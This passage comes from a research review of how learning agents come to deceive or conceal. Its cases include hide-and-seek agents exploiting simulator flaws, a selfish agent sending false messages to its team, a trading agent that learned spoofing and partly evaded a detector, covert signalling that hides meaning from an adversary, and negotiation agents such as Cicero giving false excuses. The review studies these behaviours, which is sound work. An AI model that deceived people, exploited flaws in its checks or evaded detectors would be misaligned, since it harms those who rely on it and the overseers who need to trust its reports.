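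Results from the 2011 study suggest that robots gained little by luring rivals away. In one version, Mitri and colleagues deducted 0.04 points for every moment a robot's lamp was on. Total lamp use then rose with relatedness, which it had not done without the penalty. Unrelated robots thus used their lamps less than related ones, even though a feeding robot earned 25 times the penalty. When there was no penalty, unrelated robots may have lit up away from the food mainly because nothing selected against it.

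A more direct test would be to disable a robot's lamp only when the robot is away from the food. If its score then fell because more rivals reached the food, lighting up elsewhere would meet the definition of deception used here. If its score stayed the same, the false signals would be a by-product of robots lighting up at random and evolving to stop only near the food.

### What such a small network can do

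A robot can hide food by following a very simple rule. Suppose the constant input pushes the lamp towards "on" with a strength of 0.3, and the food sensor pushes it towards "off" with a strength of 0.9. Ignoring the effect of any visible light, the lamp is on everywhere except at the food. The rule doesn't represent other robots or what they might believe, so the robot would turn its lamp off at the food even if it were alone in the arena.

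This puts the robots near the bottom of the scale that Smith and colleagues adapted from animal research, alongside the stick insect, whose shape fools predators. Selection favoured the behaviour for its effect on other robots, but no robot chose it for that reason or learned it during a trial. A robot's only memory was a fading trace of food or poison, so it could not remember which robots had followed its light or try a different trick when the first one failed.

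## Learning agents that hide, hold secret roles and send messages

Agents with larger neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning, learned to deceive in some experiments but not in others. They might be expected to mislead each other more than the lamp robots did because, unlike those robots, they can remember earlier parts of a game and try many more ways of winning it. One agent learned to send its teammates false reports, and a simulated stock trader learned to fake demand for its shares. Most agents with secret roles did not learn to pretend, though they had an obvious reason to. None of these agents had recorded human behaviour to copy.

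### Hide-and-seek

For *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, and boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The hiders had time to prepare while the seekers could not move. After that, the hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' score was the reverse. OpenAI notes in its own account of the work that agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

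At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. Then the hiders learned to push boxes into the doorways of a room and lock them there. The seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, according to the technology site Packt Hub, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them before they hid. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

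Box surfing exploited a flaw in the simulator, which let agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues describe two tricks that the hiders found. They could send a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. In an early version with no outer boundary, they could also pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers stopped this by enclosing the play area and penalising agents that left it.

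These tricks violated the designers' assumptions about the simulator, but none of them gave the seekers a false belief. A locked box in a doorway blocks the view, but a seeker that infers hiders are in the room is right. Locking the ramps away limits what the seekers can do, whatever they believe. An empty, barricaded room that drew the seekers away from the hiders would be a false signal, but OpenAI reports nothing like it. The hiders had little reason to learn this, because they already scored the maximum in a closed and locked shelter.

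The hiders therefore learned concealment, which was directly rewarded. A hider behind a box would score even if the seekers wandered around at random, so its behaviour did not have to influence anyone. The agents' skill at moving objects was also narrow. When OpenAI gave them other tasks, they could not apply it after a small amount of further training. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with agents built on models pretrained on web data, so they do not learn from scratch.

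### A bonus for misleading others

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents on *Rescue the General*, a game in which most players, unlike those in hide-and-seek, don't know who is on which side. The main version has four blue soldiers, one red and one green. The blue soldiers know which direction the general is in and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red soldier has to find the general and shoot him. The green soldier earns points by harvesting trees. Only the red soldier can see which team another soldier belongs to.

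Red scores 10 if the general dies, 5 if time runs out and −10 if blue rescues him. Soldiers can only move and shoot, so they have to mislead each other through those actions. For example, red could walk with the blue soldiers like a teammate until they led it to the general.

Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of agents, with four training runs in each. One group received only the game's own rewards. In the other, red also received a bonus for actions that should make other players less likely to think it was red. The bonus was −log ρ, where

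ρ = (the probability that a red soldier would take this action) / (the probability that an onlooker would expect from a soldier whose team it does not know).

Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that another soldier is red. In the current situation, red soldiers would shoot 50% of the time and others 5% of the time, so the blue soldier would expect a shot with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. If the other soldier shoots, ρ is about 3.6, the suspicion rises from 20% to 71%, and a red shooter loses 1.3 in bonus. If the other soldier instead helps to drag the general, which a red soldier would do 10% of the time and others 40%, ρ is about 0.29, the suspicion falls to about 6%, and a red helper gains 1.2.

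To calculate the bonus, each agent had a second network that learned to predict what the other agents believed about it. This network was trained by comparing its predictions with the others' actual guesses. The researchers discarded the network after training, so any misleading behaviour had to be part of how red had learned to play.

Under this formula, red can earn a positive bonus on average only if onlookers misjudge how red soldiers behave or what this one could see. If onlookers know both exactly, then the more often red soldiers help with the rescue, the less helping suggests that a soldier is not red. Red can then do no better than act exactly like everyone else, which earns a bonus of zero.

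#### What the bonus changed

By the end of training, blue soldiers who had trained against ordinary reds assigned an average probability of 0.707 to each player's true role. Those who had trained against reds with the bonus assigned 0.617. Aitchison and colleagues note that this is below the 0.659 a blue soldier would get from knowing only how many players each team has, but the margins of error are 0.07 and 0.08, so the two ranges overlap and both include 0.659. The bonus probably made red harder to identify, but these figures do not show that blue would have done better by ignoring what it saw.

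Red's average score rose from −8.71 without the bonus to −7.21 with it. Since red gets −10 for a rescue and 5 or 10 otherwise, it must have prevented the rescue in roughly 6% to 9% of games without the bonus and 14% to 19% with it. The difference appeared only at the end of training. Blue teams that faced misleading reds took longer to learn to win but eventually did just as well.

Without the bonus, neither red nor blue learned to mislead. This makes sense for blue, whose soldiers have to recognise each other to work together. For red, Aitchison and colleagues suggest that pretending may be less useful in this game than they had expected, or that a disguise that works may be too hard to learn.

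The higher scores count against the first explanation, at least in its simplest form. The researchers left the bonus out of those scores, so the reds that had learned to mislead did play better. If they did so by misleading blue, the ordinary reds missed a strategy that would have raised their scores. But the gain was small, and the bonus could have helped in another way, for instance by encouraging red to stay near other soldiers and so find the general more often. Training red with the bonus and then continuing without it could separate the explanations. If red kept misleading blue, the behaviour would be useful even without the bonus, and the difficulty would lie in discovering it. The behaviour was probably not worth much if it faded.

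The green soldier was an exception. It never received a bonus and acted honestly at first, but its actions became increasingly misleading about its role. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pass for green, which made blue hostile to green soldiers, so green had to avoid looking green. If so, green learned to send a false signal purely because of its effect on others. This explanation is a better fit for the runs in which red had a reason to pretend than for those in which it did not, and the researchers did not test it.

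### Secret roles and public votes

In *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022), players with secret roles can accuse each other. Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship while one impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Everyone moves to a room to vote if a crewmate sees the beam from outside its reach, or if 200 time steps pass without a vote. Voting lasts 25 steps, during which each player can see the others' latest votes and change its own. A player with at least half of the final votes is out of the game, and the crew wins if that player is the impostor.

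Voting carries no penalty, and votes are the only explicit messages, so an impostor could use them to cast suspicion on an innocent player. Players received 4 points for winning, −4 for losing, and smaller amounts for handling fuel and for freezing or being frozen, but no reward for seeming innocent.

In five of ten training runs, the impostor came to win mainly by freezing the crew. The crew won mainly by voting in three runs and by collecting fuel in the other two. In some runs the impostor learned to freeze only players who were alone, which is a form of concealment because it avoids witnesses.

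The evidence for false accusations comes from one game. The impostor followed the pink crewmate and tried to freeze it, but missed. It was unclear which of them had fired. Most of the votes went to these two, and the group removed pink. The impostor then failed to freeze the green crewmate, who immediately voted against it. The impostor voted against green, then switched to blue, who was voting against a player already out of the game. The purple crewmate finally sided with green, and the impostor lost.

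This looks like an attempt to shift the blame, but Kopparapu and colleagues offer it as an interpretation of a single game. They did not measure whether the impostor's votes changed anyone else's. Hiding those votes from the crew during training would show whether the impostor's voting depended on its effect on the crew. The impostor may also have had little need for such votes, since it has no reason to seem innocent if the crew cannot identify it. In half of the runs it won by freezing the crew so efficiently that, according to Kopparapu and colleagues, the crew got too little feedback to learn a counter-strategy.

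### A selfish sender in a cooperative team

The clearest false messages come from an experiment in which the receivers had already learned to rely on other agents' messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a team of agents to cooperate on a grid. In one task, six agents earned rewards for entering cells that no agent had visited. Each agent had information only about its surroundings and where it had been, so it learned to exchange messages, which were lists of numbers, with agents nearby.

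Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one member of the team with a selfish agent, whose reward depended only on its own score. They kept the other agents' networks fixed while the selfish agent learned. For comparison, they trained another selfish agent that could not send messages. They then let the team resume learning. They repeated the experiment on a task in which only half the map counted, and on one in which 16 agents had to reach separate destinations without blocking each other. The table gives the average score per agent.

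| Task | Agents | Selfish agent cannot send messages | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team resumes learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole map | Selfish agent | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | Rest of team | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Cover half the map | Selfish agent | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | Rest of team | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reach a destination | Selfish agent | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
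| | Rest of team | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Messages at least doubled the selfish agent's average score in every task and lowered the team's average score. The scores varied widely from game to game, especially in the last task.

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent saw. When they applied this network to the selfish agent's messages, the reconstructions were false. This alone could mean that the selfish agent was using a different code, but its teammates still read messages in the old code, and their internal estimates of which cells the team had covered also became wrong. An agent whose estimate wrongly marks an area as covered will go elsewhere and leave the rewards there for the sender.

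Another control tested whether this depended on competition by placing a barrier between the selfish agent's area and the team's. Without competition for cells, sending messages made no difference to the scores. The reward included no term for misleading others, and the messages helped the sender only by changing what others did, so they meet the definition of deception used here.

However, the training method gave the selfish agent unusual help. The training program could inspect the networks through which the agent's messages affected its teammates' actions, so it could calculate how a slight change in a message would change each teammate's next move. It could then adjust the message to raise the selfish agent's score. An agent that learned only from its own successes and failures would have to send many different messages to find out what effects they had.

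Once the team resumed learning, it recovered most of its loss, and the selfish agent scored less than it had without messages. But each stage favoured the side that was learning. The selfish agent first adapted to a team that could not change, and the team then adapted to messages it had already encountered. Blumenkamp and Prorok leave to future work the case where both sides learn at the same time. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence for teams that cannot retrain, based on a record of their neighbours' visible actions.

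Agents can also learn to hide the meaning of a message. *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, by Yu, Mu and Goodman, describes a game in which a speaker has to tell a listener which object it means without letting an adversary find out. The agents managed this when they had extra training time or shared knowledge about the adversary. Their languages ended up with fewer messages, each with more meanings. As in hide-and-seek, the task itself requires concealment.

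### False orders in a simulated market

Traders on a stock exchange can see an order book, the list of current offers to buy and sell. A trader who owns shares can place large offers to buy more, wait for others to take them as a sign of demand and push up the price, then sell the shares and cancel the offers. This is called spoofing and is illegal in the United States. The offers mislead other traders because an offer to buy usually comes from someone who wants to buy.

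Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, had used reinforcement learning to model why traders manipulate markets. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, asked whether a program trained only to make money would start spoofing by accident. His simulated market had 1,000 traders who acted on their own estimates of a share's value and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. The learning trader's reward was its profit or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every request to the exchange.

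Byrd trained a detector to recognise spoofing, using orders from a hand-written spoofing program. The detector scores each sequence of twenty orders and cancellations from 0 to 1. The table compares the learning trader with two fixed programs, one honest and one that spoofs.

| Trader | Average daily profit | Detector score | Average result for a fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest program | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
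| Fixed spoofing program | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner that can only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learner with all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with all actions, guided away from spoofing | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The learner that could use all actions discovered spoofing without any reward for it, although an honest strategy would also have made money. It occasionally lost very large amounts, probably when somebody accepted one of its false offers and it had to buy the shares.

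The fast traders' losses are strong evidence that the false orders influenced them. Multiplying each average by the number of traders of that kind gives a total loss of about $7 million a day for the fast traders. Surprisingly, the spoofer received less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 slower traders.

Byrd's restricted learner is an imperfect control because it lacked the ability to make ordinary low offers as well as the ability to cancel. A cleaner test would leave the learner all its actions but have the fast traders ignore its offers. If the learner then stopped placing and cancelling offers, it must have been doing so because of their effect on other traders.

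For the guided learner, Byrd reduced the probability of any action that the detector associated with spoofing, and the detector's average score fell almost to zero. The learner still made more than forty times as much as the honest program, and a typical fast trader still lost about fifty times as much. Some of this may come from legitimate use of the learner's extra actions. The learner may also have learned to manipulate the market in ways the detector could not recognise, and Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour that the detector picks up.

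American law defines spoofing as making an offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone accepts, and the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading. Byrd concludes that a program that learned to spoof by accident might not currently break the law. Its orders would still count as deception under the definition based on effect, if the behavior persists because of how other traders respond.

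### Why some agents learned to mislead and others did not

Whether agents learn to mislead others depends partly on whether it benefits them. The selfish agent's messages gained it nothing when no other agent wanted the same cells, and hiders in a locked shelter had no use for a decoy. This doesn't fully explain why the red soldiers without a bonus were honest, since the ones that learned to mislead scored higher in the game itself.

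It also matters whether anyone already responds to the signal. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, trained a sender and a receiver, both from scratch. The sender sees a point on a circle and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a point. The sender wants the receiver to choose the point it saw, while the receiver wants to choose one a fixed angle away. When this angle was small, the agents learned to communicate. As it grew, the messages carried less information. From 120° they carried almost none, and at 180°, where the agents' interests were completely opposed, they carried none after some early instability. Greater conflict mostly led to uninformative messages, as in the babbling equilibrium described earlier, rather than successful lies.

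In one variant, Noukhovitch and colleagues let the sender send any number instead of choosing from a fixed list. In the best runs with angles of 120° and 150°, the receiver learned to work out its own target from the message, which left the sender worse off than if the receiver had guessed at random. They call this manipulation, although the messages contained the information the receiver needed. A measure of how strongly messages influence a receiver is therefore not enough to show that a sender is deceiving anyone.

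Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent and Byrd's trader used signals that others already trusted. The team had learned to rely on honest messages before the selfish agent arrived, and the fast traders were built to treat offers as a sign of demand. Neither group could learn to ignore the deceiver while it was learning. Both experiments are therefore good evidence that a learner will exploit existing trust, but weak evidence that deception would last among agents that all keep learning. In poker, by contrast, even an opponent that keeps learning gains by paying attention to bets, because bets put chips at risk.

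The strategies also differ greatly in how hard they are to find. Byrd's trader had six possible actions, and he described the market to it with seven yes-or-no conditions, so it had at most 128 situations to learn about. The selfish agent's training could calculate how each message affected its teammates. A red soldier in *Rescue the General* had to discover a long series of harmless-looking moves that brought a reward only if it reached the general, so a partly learned disguise might bring none. Aitchison and colleagues also designed a system that let soldiers vote to remove a player, but they left it out because the agents never learned to use it effectively.

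Hide-and-seek shows how easily an experiment can miss a strategy that works. OpenAI varied the batch size, the amount of experience used for each update to the agents' networks. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away with larger batches, but not with the two smallest sizes, 8,000 and 16,000, within the number of games allowed. Someone who had seen only the small-batch results might have concluded that locking the ramps away was useless. The honest red soldiers could be a similar case, since each run in that experiment ended after 300 million interactions and the benefit of the bonus appeared only near the end.

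## Negotiating agents trained with and without human dialogue

Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent lied in a code that only its teammates could read. Programs that lie in English have, in the known cases, learned the language from people. One of the best-known examples of deceptive AI, a program that haggled over books, hats and balls, learned from thousands of conversations between people before it received any reward, so it cannot show that deception arises without imitation. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deal or No Deal?* that their agents had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design, simply by trying to achieve their goals", which, on its own, wrongly suggests that the agents had no human examples.

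### A negotiator that learned from people first

In the game, two negotiators see the same five to seven items and exchange messages about how to divide them. The items are worth 10 points in total to each negotiator, but neither can see how much the other values each item. Every item is worth something to at least one negotiator and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. After ten turns, either can end the talks without a deal. Both score 0 if that happens or if they report different versions of what they agreed.

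Lewis and colleagues first paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play the game with each other. They earned 15 cents per conversation and a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. A neural network then learned to predict these 5,808 conversations word by word. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

In the second stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train this network to raise its score in 4,086 simulated conversations with a fixed copy of itself. They kept the copy fixed because the language drifted away from English when both sides learned. For the same reason, they trained the network on the human conversations again after every four reward updates, so imitation continued throughout this stage.

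Some versions also planned ahead. Before each turn, they generated ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result. The table gives average scores, counting failed negotiations as 0.

| Version | Against the imitation model | Against people | Share of talks with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
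| Imitation, then reward | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Imitation, then reward, with planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training helped much more against the imitation model than against people. The final version won 8.0 points in the deals it made with people, but people walked away from more than 40% of talks, even though this left them with nothing. The imitation model almost always gave in eventually, so the agent had learned to hold out against a partner that gave in more readily than people do.

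#### Feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which an agent asked for a worthless item and later conceded it as if compromising. In their example, two hats are worth 5 each to the agent, and four books and a ball are worth nothing. The agent offers the ball in return for everything else. The person refuses, the agent then asks only for the hats, and the person accepts. The agent scores 10 and the person 6.

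The example doesn't show that the false interest achieved anything. The person might have accepted just as quickly if the agent had asked only for the hats from the start. An agent that simply had a habit of asking for a lot would produce the same conversation. Researchers could test whether feigning interest helps by making the agent open with its final offer in half of its talks and comparing the deals.

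It is also unclear whether the tactic came from reward. Lewis and colleagues say that people were "generally honest" in the training conversations, so the imitation model would assign a deceptive message a low probability. But a few dishonest workers in thousands of conversations would be enough to provide examples, and the bonus gave workers a reason to haggle. In the published example, the plainest false statement comes from the person, who says that the ball "is not going to give me anything" when it is worth 2 points to them.

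The model may not have needed examples of lying to learn to feign interest, because someone who wants the books and someone who is only pretending to can ask for them in the same words. When two imitation models talked to each other, 76% of their messages were exact copies of messages in the training data. The human conversations therefore supplied the sentences the model needed to feign interest, even if everyone who wrote them was sincere.

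The paper doesn't report how often people asked for worthless items and then conceded them, or how often the imitation model did so before reward training. Both would be easy to count because the researchers recorded what each item was worth to each negotiator and released the data. If the model used the tactic more often after reward training, the reward probably contributed to it.

The combined effect of the two kinds of training is clearer in another habit, in which the agent started a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Human partners found this frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that, in the human conversations, such words usually came near the end and partners seldom went on bargaining after them. An agent seeking a higher score would therefore expect its offer to be accepted more often if it began this way. The agent had learned the words and their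 link with a settled deal from people, and training for a higher score led it to use them in counter-offers.

### Bargaining from scratch

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, adapted the game for agents that had never seen a human negotiate. Two agents divide up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent privately values each item from 0 to 10. They take turns, and either can accept the other's latest offer. Each game has a limit of between four and ten turns, and neither agent scores if they reach it without a deal. The agents do not know the limit because, when every game had exactly ten turns, the first agent could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

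The agents could communicate through two channels. The *proposal channel* carried the division an agent wanted, which it had to honour if the other agent accepted. The *linguistic channel* carried a string of symbols that had no meaning at the start and did not bind the sender. When only the linguistic channel was open, each agent still chose a division on every turn, but the other had to accept or refuse it without seeing it.

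Self-interested agents earned points only for their own items. With both channels open, they achieved 87% of the best possible joint score. With free messages alone they achieved 75%, slightly less than the 77% with no communication. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from the messages. It was right 21% of the time for the first agent and 25% for the second, compared with 20% for guessing without the messages.

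Other pairs, which shared one reward equal to the sum of both agents' scores, reached 99% with free messages alone, compared with 95% without communication. The network now guessed the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time, but the first agent's only 26%. One agent had learned to report what it valued, and the other to listen and work out the best division.

Selfish partners had reason to exaggerate and therefore to ignore each other's messages, as in the babbling equilibrium, while partners with a shared reward did not. Cao and colleagues suspect that memory also matters, because their agents could not remember earlier games and so lying could not damage an agent's reputation.

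The selfish agents did not lie successfully because, unlike the team that Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent joined, they never developed messages worth believing.

Binding offers can still mislead, because an agent has to honour an offer that the other accepts but can ask for items it doesn't want. The selfish agents' first offers were worth 0.24 and 0.18 more to them than their final deals, on a scale where 1 is everything they could have earned. In one published negotiation, the first agent opened by asking for four strawberries when there was only one. Opening high and then giving way can therefore develop without human examples. Cao and colleagues did not look for feigned interest, which is a more specific tactic. Some of the agents' private values were zero, so the researchers could have counted requests for items worth nothing to the agent asking.

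Selfish agents could also exploit others without misleading them. In another experiment, a selfish agent played against a community of ten, one of which cared about both players' scores. When the selfish agent moved first and used only offers, it earned 81% of its possible score against this generous agent if it could not tell its partners apart. If each partner had a name tag, it learned which one would give way and earned 96%.

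*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, mentions similar failures of free messages among selfish agents in other games. But these failures may depend on details of the game. Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' result for the free channel. In their attempt, the agent that moved first learned to hide its proposal, and a small change to the rules made communication work. This fits the results of their own circle game, where selfish agents communicated if their interests were close enough.

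### Diplomacy without human games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and the first to control 18 wins. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and players can hardly advance without this support. But only one player can win, so players also often attack their allies, which they call "stabbing".

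In no-press (or gunboat) Diplomacy, players cannot send messages. They signal through their orders instead, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking. Facebook (later Meta) built three Diplomacy agents using different amounts of human data, which makes the game useful for comparison.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the first agent, DORA, without human data, starting from random settings and using self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top players. In the seven-player game, equally good agents would average 14.3% of the points. A single DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, while a single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs.

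Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that DORA had learned to play in a way that worked well with copies of itself but did not fit how humans play. Even two DORAs from separate training runs were incompatible, with one copy of either scoring between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other. This is plausible because support in the game works only if it exactly matches the move it is meant to help, so players need to expect the same things of each other.

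*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a later tournament in which DORA played 50 games against people. Its average score was 13%, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. Three experts reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent had played. One thought DORA's friendly support orders were quite good, but that it misjudged people and did not account for revenge. The other two said it started too many fights and gave potential allies little useful help.

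Neither paper measured deception. DORA had an incentive to betray allies, but it seldom had any when it played against people. When playing with other DORA agents, it may have developed friendly signals and learned to misuse them. A human expert would probably not recognise such signals, so the fact that the experts did not mention deception is weak evidence that DORA was honest.

### Diplodocus

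The 2022 paper introduced Diplodocus, which learned by self-play but also used a model that had learned to imitate human moves. During training, each simulated player's score was

*u* − λ*D*,

where *u* is the expected result of the game, *D* measures how far its play departs from the human model, and λ sets the penalty for departing. As the calculation settles, the player chooses each action *a* with a probability proportional to

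τ(*a*) × *e*^(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where τ(*a*) is the probability that the human model gives to the action and *Q*(*a*) is the average result it leads to.

Suppose people in a certain position support an ally 90% of the time and attack it 10%, and attacking would earn 0.02 more of the total score. With λ at 0.1, the player attacks about 12% of the time. At 0.01 it attacks about 45% of the time, and at 0.0001 virtually always.

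In the tournament, Diplodocus used 0.0001 for its own moves after the first turn. When it predicted the other players' moves, it assumed they used values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and did not know its own value. Copying people therefore did little to restrain its choice among the moves it considered. The human model mattered more for predicting the other players' moves and for learning which positions were good in games with people.

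Each tournament game had one agent and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, about twice DORA's. They finished first and third in the ratings, but the margins of error were too wide to show that either was better than the best human players.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Meta's third agent, told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which he took as a friendly sign, and kept supporting his units when the support had no tactical use. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a "crippling attack".

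The support orders misled Zijlstra, but Diplodocus may not have chosen them to deceive. It computed new orders each turn by looking one turn ahead and using a learned estimate of the value of later positions. Supporting Austria may have been its best move until Zijlstra left a gap that made attacking better. One expert in the tournament noticed that the version called Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes losing the benefit of its earlier signals.

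Training could still have favoured support orders with no tactical use because players who receive them lower their guard, and this would be enough for deception by effect. One game isn't enough to tell, but researchers could count these orders across many games, then check whether the players who received them left fewer defenders behind and whether Diplodocus attacked those players more often than others. They would also have to make the same count in human games, because people signal friendship and then betray each other too, and Diplodocus could have learned the whole sequence from them.

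The experts' comments on the other agents are mixed. One admired Diplodocus-High for leaving weak allies alone when it could easily have taken their centres. BRBot was trained to get the best result against imitations of people, with no penalty for playing unlike a person. One expert said it signalled friendship to everyone while remaining ready to stab them, which seemed "a little duplicitous". Another thought its support orders were random.

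### Cicero

Cicero, the third agent, played the full game, in which players negotiate privately in writing. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, its language model was trained first on internet text and then on nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 online games. Its moves came from a separate planning system trained by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. In 40 games in an online league in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

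The designers tried to make Cicero's messages match its plans. They used a model to label each human message in the training data with the moves it implied. This model had learned only from exchanges in which a lie-detecting program classified the player as truthful. The language model learned to write messages that fitted these labels. During a game, the planner supplied the moves Cicero intended to make that turn, and the language model wrote a message to match. Filters then removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

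This did not make Cicero fully honest. It revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, so a statement that was true at the start of a negotiation could be false by the end. Honest messages could also reveal a planned attack to the target. The Cicero paper notes that people rarely announce their hostile plans truthfully, so the language model had few such messages to learn from.

Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that when Cicero decided to attack a player it had been talking to, its language model produced truthful messages about the plan, the filter rejected them all as harmful to Cicero, and Cicero sent nothing. Cicero also sometimes went quiet when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something less useful to it. This silence was concealment, and it may also have misled players who expected an ally to warn them. But it resulted from a filter that people had built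 to block messages that would harm Cicero, so Cicero did not have to discover silence as a tactic through copying or reward.

In the next round of negotiation, Cicero often apologised to the player and said it would have changed its orders if it had seen their message in time. This was presumably false, since Cicero had updated its plan when the message arrived. Players often believed the excuse and kept cooperating, which benefited Cicero, but the excuse stopped working if Cicero repeated it to the same player.

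Zijlstra presumes that the excuse came from the training data, because people often say something similar after a silence. If so, people use it for its effect on others, while Cicero used it because its language model had learned what people usually write at that point. The honesty measures probably did not filter it out because they compared messages with Cicero's planned moves, and the excuse was about the past.

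### Broken agreements and sanctions

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind used Diplomacy to study broken promises more directly. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), they let agents agree on contracts about their joint plans. Agents that could negotiate did better than agents that could not, but a group of negotiating agents was vulnerable to a member that broke its agreements. Breaking contracts gave an agent far less advantage when the others were inclined to punish it.

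Bachrach and Kramár (2022) say in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that sanctions on broken promises help keep agents honest, meaning that they keep their contracts, whatever they planned when they agreed. The result fits Cao and colleagues' suspicion about memory, because agents can punish a cheat only if they remember what it did. Sanctions probably work less well near the end of a game, when a cheat has little left to lose.

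These experiments should not be counted as evidence about training from scratch. The DORA paper lists an earlier Diplomacy agent by several of the same DeepMind researchers among those that started from human data. The results show that an agent can benefit from breaking agreements, which is one of the conditions for learning to do it. They do not show that agents without human examples would discover how.

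### Tactics from reward and wording from people

The table puts the negotiators in order of how much human behaviour they learned from.

| System | Human behaviour used in training | How it could signal | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' selfish agents | None | Binding offers, free symbols | Inflated first offers, almost meaningless symbols |
| DORA | None | Orders on the board | Poor cooperation with people |
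| Diplodocus | Moves | Orders on the board | Friendly support followed by an attack |
| Lewis and colleagues' agent | Conversations | English messages | Feigned interest, "Deal" before a counter-offer |
| Cicero | Moves and messages | Orders and English messages | Silence before hostile moves, false excuses |

One reading is that agents learn profitable tactics from reward, such as asking for more than they need or attacking an ally who has lowered its guard, and learn from human data how to send signals that people will believe. Saying "Deal" before a counter-offer fits this reading best. DORA fits too, because an agent can't easily betray people's trust if they don't understand its friendly signals. But imitation can supply the tactic as well as the words, as it probably did with Cicero's excuse. Trusted signals can also develop without human data, as they did among the team of agents in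 Blumenkamp and Prorok's study.

The table does not show that more human data causes more deception, because the systems played different games with different ways to signal, and only Cicero had a filter that could stop it from sending messages. The observers also differed. Zijlstra described memorable games against Diplodocus and the behaviour of Cicero, which he had helped to develop, while the experts who judged DORA saw only records of its games. Such observers are most likely to notice deception that looks human, so they are more likely to miss it in systems that learned without people.

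The 2022 tournament could support a fairer comparison. DORA, BRBot and both versions of Diplodocus each played 50 games under the same rules against the same pool of people, so researchers could count how often each agent supported a player and then attacked them. However, the agents also differ in how they learned and planned. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent, DNVI, in much the same way as DORA, but started from networks that had learned to imitate people. Comparing games among copies of DORA with games among copies of DNVI would come closer to isolating the effect of the human data, if researchers first worked out what each group's signals meant to its members.

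## Systems that misled the people or tests that judged them

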